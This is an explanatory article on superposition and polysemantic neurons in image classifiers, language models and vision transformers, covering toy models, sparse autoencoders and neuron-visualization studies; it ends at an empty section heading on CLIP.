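# Superposition and polysemantic neurons in vision transformers and language models

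## Neurons, features and superposition in image and text models

Many neurons in trained neural networks, including image and text networks, respond to several unrelated things, and superposition is the leading explanation for this. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. A neuron is one entry in such a list, usually the output of a single unit. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their answers, would like every neuron to stand for one recognisable thing, because then they could understand a network by following the connections between its neurons. Neurons that respond to one thing are called monosemantic, and those that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic.

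### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network (CNN), an older kind of image network that slides small filters over the picture. *Feature Visualization* (2017) described the neuron using synthetic pictures, made by starting from random noise and changing the pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. This method normally produces one picture, but with an extra term that pushes a batch of pictures to differ from one another, it produced cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) listed what the neuron's pictures contain: the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars.

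The neuron seems to respond to cats and cars as separate things, rather than to a property they share, such as sleekness. If it detected sleekness, an explainer from AISafety.info points out, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets, and these should appear when researchers generate many different pictures that activate it strongly. Instead, the pictures show whiskers, which no car has, and car fronts, which look like no part of a cat. Synthetic pictures are good evidence here because they contain only what raised the activation, whereas a photograph may contain whiskers by accident.

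This rules out sleekness, but not every possible shared property. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a part of a model that tracks entropy. Its activation rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so the researcher wrongly concludes that it is polysemantic. Things described as unrelated are only unrelated as far as people can tell, though it seems safe to assume that cat faces and car fronts are unrelated.

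Text models also have polysemantic neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons make computations harder to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

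### An observation, a cause and an assumption

Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is a hypothesis about why it happens, though people often use "polysemantic" and "in superposition" interchangeably. The hypothesis rests on an assumption about what features are.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or the fact that a text is in Korean. The assumption is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, the space with one axis for every entry in a layer's list of activations. If the unit vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is present, then the activation vector x is roughly

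x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant offset. On any one input nearly all the strengths are zero, since most things are absent from most pictures and most texts. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that activations really do have this form, as sparse sums of nearly orthogonal (perpendicular) feature directions. It doesn't require simple features. Detecting a dog's snout takes many nonlinear steps, and only the last one, from feature strengths to activations, has to be linear. Nor does it require features to line up with neurons. A neuron is a direction as well, the one along its own axis, but a feature can point anywhere.

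In superposition, a network can store more features than a layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions seem slightly active too. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in a toy network in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They argue that sparsity keeps interference low, because features that are rarely active rarely interfere with each other.

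In InceptionV1, one neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature has no dedicated neuron and is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues interpret this mixing as in some sense deliberate, because the previous layer already had a clean car neuron. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear together.

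If a layer holds more features than neurons, some neurons have to serve several features, so superposition causes polysemanticity. But polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. A network can compute the product of x and y from the squares of x + y and x − y, and its neurons will then respond to both inputs even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Bricken and colleagues give another example, with a single on/off neuron and four features that never occur together, each followed by a different next word. If the neuron fires for feature A alone, the lowest achievable prediction error (cross-entropy) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for A or B, the error is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without overlapping feature directions.

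Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on layers wide enough to give every feature its own neuron. Even in these layers, random starting weights sometimes put several features on the same neuron, and pressure towards sparse activations can keep them there. Finding many polysemantic neurons is therefore weak evidence for superposition. According to the survey, the evidence should show that more features can be recovered from a layer than the layer has dimensions, which is much harder to demonstrate.

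### From text and images to tokens

Today's language models and many image models are transformers. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens and keeps a vector of numbers for each one.

A language model splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000 entries, and looks up a learned vector for each token. Images have no such vocabulary. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into a grid of square patches, lists each patch's pixel values, and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to produce a token. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives HW/P² tokens, so a 224 by 224 image gives 196 tokens with 16-pixel patches and 49 with 32-pixel patches. The model also adds a learned vector for each position. When training begins, these vectors hold no information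 about which patches are neighbours, so a ViT has to learn the two-dimensional layout from data, while a CNN has it built into every layer.

Most vision transformers add a class token in front of the patches. This token doesn't correspond to any part of the picture. It gathers information from all the patches as they pass through the network, and the final classifier uses only its vector. Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* compares vision interpretability to language interpretability seen in a fun-house mirror. The main differences fit in a small table.

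| | Language model | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Token | a piece of text from a fixed list | a patch of pixels, with no list to look it up in |
| Tokens that can pass information to a given token | itself and earlier ones | all of them |
| Where the output comes from | each position, which predicts the next token | usually the class token, which stands for the whole image |

The missing vocabulary matters because a yellow patch on a goldfinch, to use Joseph's example, could count as "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal".

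Vision transformers also differ in what they learn from. The original ViT learned from class labels. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder to give matching images and captions similar vectors. DINOv2 learned from images alone.

After the first step, text and image models work in nearly the same way. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as the token's initial vector. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. Feed-forward layers handle each token separately. They multiply the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, apply a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiply by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream. The neurons are the entries of the longer vector after the nonlinear function. ViT-Base, the smallest model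 of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, has a stream of 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 feed-forward layers. Language models typically have the same four-to-one ratio, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

### Why neurons, and why not stream coordinates

Neurons are a natural place to look for features because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes the neurons' axes from all other directions. For example, ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) again. The result therefore depends on the choice of axes. Interpretability researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis. Features in it have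 a reason to line up with neurons, but they don't have to, as the cat-and-car neuron shows.

No activation function acts on the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Layers read it and write to it through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream, rotate all the matrices to match, and have a model that behaves identically. In theory, then, coordinate 412 of the stream is no more likely to be meaningful than any other direction. In practice, some coordinates stand out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter language model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 stream coordinates took on extreme values. They ruled out rounding errors and the normalisation step as causes. They mainly suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update of each parameter separately,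 but did not claim to have proved it. The later post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* follows this up by comparing Adam with plain gradient descent. Rotating the parameters before training and rotating them back afterwards would not change the model that gradient descent produces, but it would change the one that Adam produces. Models that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained with random rotations built in performed just as well, so the extreme coordinates look like a side effect and give no reason to interpret the stream one coordinate at a time.

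Still, superposition seems most likely in the residual stream, because everything the layers pass to each other goes through it. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one. If the stream contains features, researchers need a way to find their directions without relying on its axes.

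### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active entries of a large dictionary of features. Researchers train it on activations collected from the model under study, whose own weights stay fixed. In the TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled up to 16 million features on GPT-4, the equations are

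z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the activation vector and b is a learned offset. The encoder matrix W_enc gives every feature in the dictionary a score, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of k directions plus the offset. This builds the linear representation hypothesis into the network. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂.

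In a made-up example, the stream has three dimensions, the dictionary has four features and k = 2. Let x = (4, 4, 3) and b = (0.6, 0.3, 1), so x − b = (3.4, 3.7, 2). For simplicity, the encoder scores each feature by the dot product of x − b with the feature's own direction.

| Feature | Direction | Really present | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| wheel | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
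| grass | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| sky | (−0.64, 0.48, 0.6) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The decoder adds 5 times the fur direction to 2 times the wheel direction, which gives (3, 4, 2), then adds the offset back to get x̂ = (3.6, 4.3, 3). The input contains no sky, but sky scores 0.8 because its direction overlaps with those of wheel and grass. This false score is interference. TopK removes it, but also removes grass, which is faintly present in the input. With k = 3, the autoencoder would have kept sky and still dropped grass, because sky scores higher. A trained encoder can do better than this one because its weights don't have to match the decoder's, and because directions in a 768-dimensional space can overlap far less than four directions must in three dimensions.

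Two numbers usually describe how well an autoencoder does. L0 is the average number of dictionary features active on one token. In the example it is 2, and with TopK it always equals k. Older autoencoders kept features sparse by penalizing the total activation, so their L0 was only known after training. The penalty also shrank every activation towards zero. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the reconstruction's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation. In the example, the reconstruction's squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. If b is the average, guessing it would give a squared error of 29.25, so the explained variance is about 99%. In practice, researchers sum both errors over many tokens before dividing.

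A high score does not guarantee that a dictionary is informative or that its reconstructions preserve the model's performance. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could have an entry for every possible vector and so rebuild each activation perfectly with one active feature, but nobody would learn anything from it. Small reconstruction errors can also matter a lot to the model's performance. When they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions from their largest autoencoder, it recovered 98.2% of the performance it loses when the layer's activations are set to zero, but it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. A more direct check on a feature is steering, in which researchers change the feature's strength inside the running model and see whether the output changes as they would expect from the feature's label.

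Sparse autoencoders came into wide use on language models, but they also reconstruct the activations of image networks well. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used them to split some of that network's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained them on every layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, and for each layer selected autoencoders that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. Good reconstruction doesn't settle whether vision transformers have features that people can interpret, or only directions that happen to compress well. It is also unclear how far methods built for text still work when tokens don't come from a vocabulary and the output is read from a class token. If the features are interpretable, it remains unclear whether they outnumber the dimensions in images as in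 text, which would make superposition a general property of deep networks.

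## A toy network that stores more features than it has dimensions

Nobody has a list of the features in a real trained network, so researchers can't check directly whether they outnumber the dimensions. Elhage and colleagues got around this with a toy network whose inputs are the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for the strength of each feature. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

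h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i in the m-dimensional space, so WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair of directions. Its diagonal entries determine how strongly each feature contributes to its own output, and the other entries determine how much features interfere with each other's outputs. The vector b adds an offset to each output.

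The experimenters choose how sparse and how important the features are. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over features and inputs, where the importance Iᵢ sets how much errors on feature i count. In one experiment, 20 features had to fit into 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU always stored the five most important features and dropped the other 15. With the ReLU, the network did the same when every feature was present in every input. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, at first by putting less important ones in pairs that point in opposite directions.

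If two features point in opposite directions and only one is active, the active one pushes the other's output below zero, and the ReLU removes this error by setting the output to zero. Without the ReLU, the error remains and always outweighs the benefit of storing an extra feature.

### When sharing a dimension pays off

The smallest version has two features and one dimension, so W is a pair of numbers. [1, 0] stores only the first feature, and [0, 1] stores only the second. [1, −1] stores both, one as a positive number and the other as a negative one, which works unless both are present, when they cancel out.

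*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* compares these options for features that are either on or off, each on with probability p. Storing one feature and always outputting 0 for the other gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing fails only when both features are on, which happens with probability p². The network then misses both, so the expected error is 2p², which is lower than p if p is below a half. If the network instead uses the offset b to output the ignored feature's average, the error from ignoring it falls to p(1 − p), and sharing has the lower error only if p is below a third. For features that are on 5% of the time, ignoring one this way gives an error of 0.0475, and sharing gives 0.005.

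Elhage and colleagues trained many such networks, varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. When one feature mattered much more than the other, the network stored only that one. When both were sparse and similarly important, it stored both in the same dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp because each option has its own loss, and the best option switches where two losses cross. Elhage and colleagues call this switch a phase change. Tom McGrath's exact calculation adds a case in which both features are common and important. The network may then give them the same direction and output a blend of the two.

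### The pentagon

When a network with two dimensions is trained on five equally important features, each present in 5% of inputs, the directions it learns form a regular pentagon. A version simplified for hand calculation uses five vectors of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart, and an offset of −0.309 for every feature. The dot product of two neighbouring vectors is cos 72° = 0.309, and that of two non-neighbours is cos 144° = −0.809.

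Suppose only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1. Its output is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. Its two neighbours get 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and the other two get −0.809 − 0.309, which the ReLU turns into 0. Only the active feature has a nonzero output, though that output underestimates its strength.

Now suppose that features 1 and 3, which are 144 degrees apart, are both active. Each gets 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which becomes 0, so the network fails to recover either one. It also wrongly outputs 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309 for feature 2, which lies between them and is absent.

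| Active features, each at strength 1 | Their outputs | Outputs of the others |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.691 | all 0 |
| Two neighbours | 1 and 1 | all 0 |
| Two non-neighbours | 0 and 0 | 0.309 for the one between them, 0 for the rest |
| All five | all 0 | none left |

No decoder can recover the last case, because the five vectors add up to zero and the compressed input is identical to an empty one. Neighbours are recovered perfectly, since each adds exactly what the offset subtracts. Recovery therefore depends on which features tend to occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks gave perpendicular directions to features that occur together if there was room, and otherwise put them side by side. Features that never occur together tended to point away from each other.

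A trained network can correct the low reading by making the vectors longer. With a length of 1.203 and an offset of −0.447, a single feature at strength 1 gives an output of 1, and its neighbours still give 0. But any feature weaker than 0.309 also gives 0, as in the simplified version.

Superposition therefore needs inputs in which few features are active together. If each of the five features is present 5% of the time, only about 10% of the non-empty inputs contain more than one. If each is present half the time, about 84% contain more than one, and the pentagon would fail on most inputs. The theory thus predicts that networks will behave differently depending on how sparse their data is, so it matters how many features are active at once in image and text models. Researchers have estimated this number for CLIP and GPT-2.

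### Dividing up the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as a limited budget that the features compete for. They define the capacity of feature i, roughly the fraction of a dimension it gets, as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is its direction and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1, and one in an opposite pair has ½. In the pentagon, each has 1/(1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = ⅖, so the five together use up the two dimensions. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues, who use the same quantity under another name, trained a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions and found that capacities clustered at such fractions, including ⅔ for triangles and ¾ for tetrahedra. They suspect that these neat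 shapes are partly a quirk of the toy network.

According to Scherlis and colleagues, the loss is lowest when a little more capacity for any feature that shares dimensions would reduce the loss by the same amount. A feature gets a full dimension if even the last small part of it would reduce the loss by more than that amount, and gets no capacity if even the first small part would reduce it by less. The most important features therefore get their own dimensions, middling ones share, and the rest are not represented.

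They solved this exactly for a network that computes a weighted sum of squared features with fewer neurons than features. Whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis k, the average of x⁴ for a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. If k is at most 3, the kurtosis of a bell curve, no features share. If k is higher, a feature shares when its importance is between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is the importance needed for a full dimension. A feature that is zero 95% of the time and otherwise takes the values +a and −a equally often has a kurtosis of 20, so such features share if their importance is between about a tenth of λ and λ. If the same features were active half the time, their kurtosis would be 2 and they would never share. These results agree qualitatively with those from the original toy network, which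 had a different design and task.

### How many features can be active at once

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) analyzes networks too large to work through by hand. It keeps the formula ReLU(WᵀWx + b) but uses on/off features, and requires only that the outputs of the active features be positive and all others zero. With n features in d dimensions, well-spread directions and randomly chosen active features, this almost always works for up to roughly d/log n active features. If it has to work for every possible combination, the limit is roughly √d. In one example, 50 features share 25 dimensions. The theorem guarantees correct outputs for every combination of up to three active features, but a particular combination of six also gives correct outputs. The results mainly show how the limits grow. Doubling the dimensions roughly doubles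 the limit for random combinations, but raises the limit for every combination by only about 40%.

The number of features that can be recovered also depends on the decoder. In the survey's one-dimensional example with two features, the best linear decoder can explain only half the variance of each feature, however sparse they are, whereas the ReLU decoder explains close to all of it. Researchers often test for a feature by fitting a linear predictor, called a linear probe, to a network's activations. The example shows that a poor probe score doesn't prove the feature is missing. The survey's measure of superposition, the number of recoverable features per dimension, is therefore defined only for a given decoder and acceptable error. Here it is 2 with a ReLU decoder and 0 with a linear one.

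*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains the toy network's shapes. It proves that when features use up all the capacity, they settle into groups that lie in perpendicular subspaces, so features interfere only within their own group. The paper also notes that features can share dimensions for two reasons. Marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions because they almost never come up together, and an interpreter would want to separate them. The days of the week might share dimensions because they form a cycle, and treating them as seven unrelated directions would lose that information.

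### From shared directions to polysemantic neurons

The toy network's middle layer, like the residual stream, has no privileged basis, so its dimensions are not strictly neurons. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to that layer to create neurons. With 10 features and 5 neurons, each neuron represented one feature when features were common and several when they were sparse. At intermediate sparsity, a single network contained both kinds of neuron.

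Real layers also compute new features from old ones, and it is less clear that training leads them to share neurons for this. Elhage and colleagues found that a small network could compute the absolute values of many sparse inputs with shared neurons. The survey describes a dispute over a similar task, in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. Braun and colleagues reported in 2025 that their network did better than one that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that this advantage came from an unintended mixing of the inputs in the task, and vanished without it. On the corrected task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a network trained on squared error handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. When they instead penalised the fourth power of the error, which punishes large errors more, the network handled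 all 100, using 5 to 7 neurons per input and 10 to 12 inputs per neuron. Sparse features therefore do not always lead a network to share neurons, and the training objective also matters.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) studied compression with features learned from real text. They trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer to be active on any token. Most of these neurons were easy to interpret. Given a short description of a neuron, another language model predicted with 87% accuracy which new texts would activate it, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary network with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

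They then trained a layer of only 1,024 neurons, with no limit on how many could be active, to reproduce the outputs of one of these sparse layers. When a sparse neuron was active, about 20 of the 1,024 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the dense layer's activity. Each dense neuron, in turn, drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron performed four unrelated functions, including predicting body parts after "own" and time expressions after "upon". The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairings.

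The 150 follows from the 20, since 8,192 sparse neurons with 20 places each, divided among 1,024 neurons, gives 160 per neuron, which is close to 150. The more informative result is that each sparse neuron ends up in only about 20 neurons, when it could have been spread over the whole layer. The experiment shows that squeezing many sparse features into fewer neurons produces polysemantic neurons like those in ordinary language models. It doesn't show that ordinary layers contain a hidden sparse layer, because the researchers built one into this network.

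### Counting effective features

For networks without a known list of features, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number with a sparse autoencoder. They add up each dictionary feature's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives its share pᵢ. The number of effective features is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

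H is the Shannon entropy of the shares. Four features with equal shares count as 4, but four with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as only 2.6. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, and a value above 1 means there are more effective features than neurons.

On 100 toy networks with 20 features and 5 neurons, the estimates correlated at 0.94 with the values calculated directly from the networks' weights. The measure also fits the prediction about sparsity. Bereska and colleagues compressed transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, tasks in which the same features are needed on almost every input. The transformers kept working down to about one dimension per effective feature, roughly 12 for reversing and 10 for sorting. With fewer dimensions, their performance collapsed and they did not switch to superposition.

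In larger networks, the absolute feature counts are not very reliable. When the penalty on activations was too weak, the count kept rising as the dictionary grew, because the autoencoder split features into finer ones. For an early feed-forward layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, the paper gives 5,600 effective features in one place and 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons, in another. Both figures far exceed the number of neurons, but both depend on an autoencoder that assumes sparse feature directions. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings.

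Elhage and colleagues also linked superposition to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to make a network fail. Because features in the toy network interfere with one another, an attacker can slightly change many unimportant features and cause a large error in an important one. They found that vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. This suggests that adversarial training, in which a network is trained on such attacks, should reduce superposition.

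Bereska and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers and on ResNet-18, a larger convolutional network. Adversarial training cut the number of effective features by up to 60% when the task had ten classes, but increased it, by up to a factor of two, when the task had only two. Narrow networks tended to lose features and wide ones to gain them. In ResNet-18, the number of features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest. Networks with spare capacity may add features that help them resist attacks. Interference could still be one cause of vulnerability, but a network can evidently become more robust without storing fewer features.

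### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Three other explanations of polysemantic neurons make different predictions from superposition.

| Cause | Observation that would support it | What superposition predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The features are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons | Some rotation of the activations gives every feature its own axis | No rotation can do this, because there are more features than axes |
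| Features landed on the same neuron by accident during training | The layer has room for all its features, and different ones share a neuron in each training run | More features than dimensions, and some of the same groupings in every run |
| The neuron means different things at different strengths | Its strength alone shows which meaning applies | Several meanings at the same strength, which only other neurons can tell apart |

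Features are most likely to be misaligned with the axes where the basis is not privileged, as in the residual stream. If two perpendicular features lie at 45 degrees to the axes, each coordinate responds to both, but rotating the activations by 45 degrees separates them perfectly. Rotation does not change the dot products between feature directions, so these are a better guide to superposition than the responses of single neurons.

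To detect accidental mixing, researchers can train the same network several times from different random starting weights. Accidental groupings of features should change from run to run, while groupings caused by superposition should partly repeat, because Elhage and colleagues found that which features are grouped together depends strongly on which ones occur together in the data. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, gives another reason not to equate mixed neurons with superposition. Earlier work found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, since the network must store backup copies of each feature on other neurons. But Bereska and colleagues found that it reduced the number of effective features by up to half, probably because the copies take up space.

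In 2024, Joseph objected that many studies look only at the images that activate a neuron most, and that some of what they call superposition may be a neuron whose meaning depends on how active it is. Her example is a politics neuron that responds to both Donald Trump and LGBTQ themes, at different levels of activation. The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 doesn't fit this explanation well, since the synthetic pictures of cats and of cars were both made to activate it as strongly as possible. For other neurons, researchers would have to look at images from the whole range of activations. Even then, a neuron with one meaning at high activation and others at low activation could still be in superposition, because interference from overlapping features also produces weak activations. A stronger test is to change the neuron's activation while the network runs and see whether later layers switch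 from one meaning to the other.

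## What single neurons in vision transformers respond to

The cat-and-car neuron belongs to a convolutional network. Researchers found it by adjusting a picture until it strongly activated the neuron, but this method produces incoherent pictures when applied unchanged to a vision transformer. In *Vision Transformer Visualization*, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem by using real photographs. They multiplied each patch by the filters in the model's first layer and followed the results through the attention layers. One filter picked out both elephants and fish, and another both dogs and cats. But their method leaves out the feed-forward layers, where a transformer's neurons are. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) made the first large attempt to find out what those neurons respond to, mostly in ViT-B/16, the ViT-Base model with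 16-pixel patches.

### Making a picture for a neuron

Ghiasi and colleagues optimise each picture over 400 steps. A ViT computes each neuron once for every patch, so they add up the neuron's activations over all patches. With the other terms, the quantity to maximise is

Σₖ [ Σₚ aₚ(Tₖ(x)) − λ · TV(Tₖ(x)) ]

where x is the picture, Tₖ(x) is one of eight randomly altered copies of it, and aₚ is the neuron's activation on patch p. (The paper prints a plus sign before λ, presumably by mistake, since that would reward noisy pictures.)

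TV is the total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has 1. The penalty favours smooth areas over speckle, though its weight λ is only 0.00005.

Each copy of the picture is shifted by up to 32 pixels, has its colours rescaled, and has random noise added to every pixel. The paper calls the last step Gaussian smoothing, although it adds noise. Without such alterations, the optimisation tends to find fine patterns that activate the neuron but mean nothing to people. A pattern that depends on exact pixel values usually won't activate the neuron in the altered copies.

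Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, object to the noise. When they removed or reduced it, the pictures became unintelligible again, and they argue that so much noise turns the method into a random search for images that activate the neuron. Pictures found this way still activate the neuron, but the noise may favour those that look sensible over others that activate it just as strongly.

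Ghiasi and colleagues also show the photographs that activate each neuron most, with a map of its activation on every patch. For one neuron in layer 5, the synthetic picture looks like gravel. The top photograph shows a lizard on a pebbly road, which alone would leave it unclear whether the neuron detects gravel or lizards. The map shows high activation on the pebbles but not on the lizard.

The method is less suited to finding polysemantic neurons. It makes one picture per neuron, without the extra term that made the pictures in a batch differ from each other and so revealed both cats and cars. If a neuron responds to two things, the picture may show only the one that activates it more, so a clear picture is weak evidence that a neuron is monosemantic.

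### Readable neurons and unreadable keys

Attention layers compute a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives. In ViT-B/16, each of these vectors has 768 entries, and the feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons.

Ghiasi and colleagues made pictures for single entries of keys, queries and values, and mostly got fine-grained patterns that looked similar in early and deep layers. The input to the attention layers, which also has 768 entries, gave roughly meaningful pictures in early layers but not in deep ones. The feed-forward neurons gave recognisable textures, parts and objects throughout the network.

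A proposed explanation is that the network represents more than 768 features with only 768 entries, so each entry has to represent several, while the 3,072 neurons are enough to represent features separately. On this account, early layers would be easier to interpret because they contain fewer features.

This is essentially the superposition hypothesis. The result fits it but could also appear without superposition. The feed-forward neurons have a privileged basis because of the layer's nonlinear function, GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Keys and queries don't have a privileged basis, because attention uses only their dot products, which stay the same if one rotates keys and queries together within each attention head. A single entry of a key is therefore an arbitrary direction, and would probably look like a mixture even if the key contained only ten perpendicular features.

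The feed-forward layer differs from the keys in both width and nonlinear function, so comparing them can't show which difference makes its neurons readable. To separate the two, researchers could train a ViT that keeps GELU but has only 768 neurons per feed-forward layer, and see whether the neurons become unreadable. They could also look for a rotation that makes every entry of the keys readable, since no such rotation exists if crowding is the cause.

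A better argument for superposition in the residual stream is that the feed-forward layer computes its 3,072 neurons from the stream's 768 dimensions. If nearly all the neurons read out different features, the stream would have to contain far more features than dimensions. However, the neurons could also combine a smaller number of features into new ones, and Ghiasi and colleagues didn't estimate how many different features either layer contains.

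### From colours and textures to objects

Ghiasi and colleagues applied their method to 38 models, including variants of the original ViT such as DeiT, Swin and ConViT. In the ViTs they examined most closely, early neurons responded to edges and textures, later ones to parts of objects, and the deepest to whole objects. CNNs show the same progression, but their design encourages it because an early filter covers only a small area of the image. A ViT can combine patches from anywhere in the image, even in its first attention layer.

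These were judgements by eye. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) instead used a program to match the images that activate each unit to a list of 20,000 English words, then counted the resulting labels. The units were the 768 outputs that each feed-forward layer adds to the stream, rather than its 3,072 neurons. The paper studied a supervised ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 and a model trained to fill in missing patches. Colours dominated the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. In the first layer of the supervised ViT, 19 outputs were labelled "green". Textures were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants in the late ones. The order was the same in ResNet-50, a widely used CNN.

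Dorszewski and colleagues analysed only outputs whose label matched better than the average for their layer, about 310 to 330 out of 768. A cut-off at the average will keep a similar share even in a layer where most labels fit badly, so this doesn't mean that about 40% of the outputs are readable. The order in which the categories appear is more reliable, and it agrees with what Ghiasi and colleagues saw.

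In all but the last layer of ViT-B/16, the patch maps also roughly outline the object or material a neuron responds to, even though attention could have mixed the patches together much earlier. In the last layer, a neuron for shopping carts is active almost evenly across the whole image. To test whether this layer spreads information over all the tokens, Ghiasi and colleagues took the classifier trained on the class token and applied it to single patches. It was right for 75.75% of images on average, compared with 84.20% for the class token. When they kept the class token away from the patches until the last layer, accuracy was 78.61%. A map from the last layer is therefore little help in locating a neuron's feature.

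### Abstract neurons in CLIP

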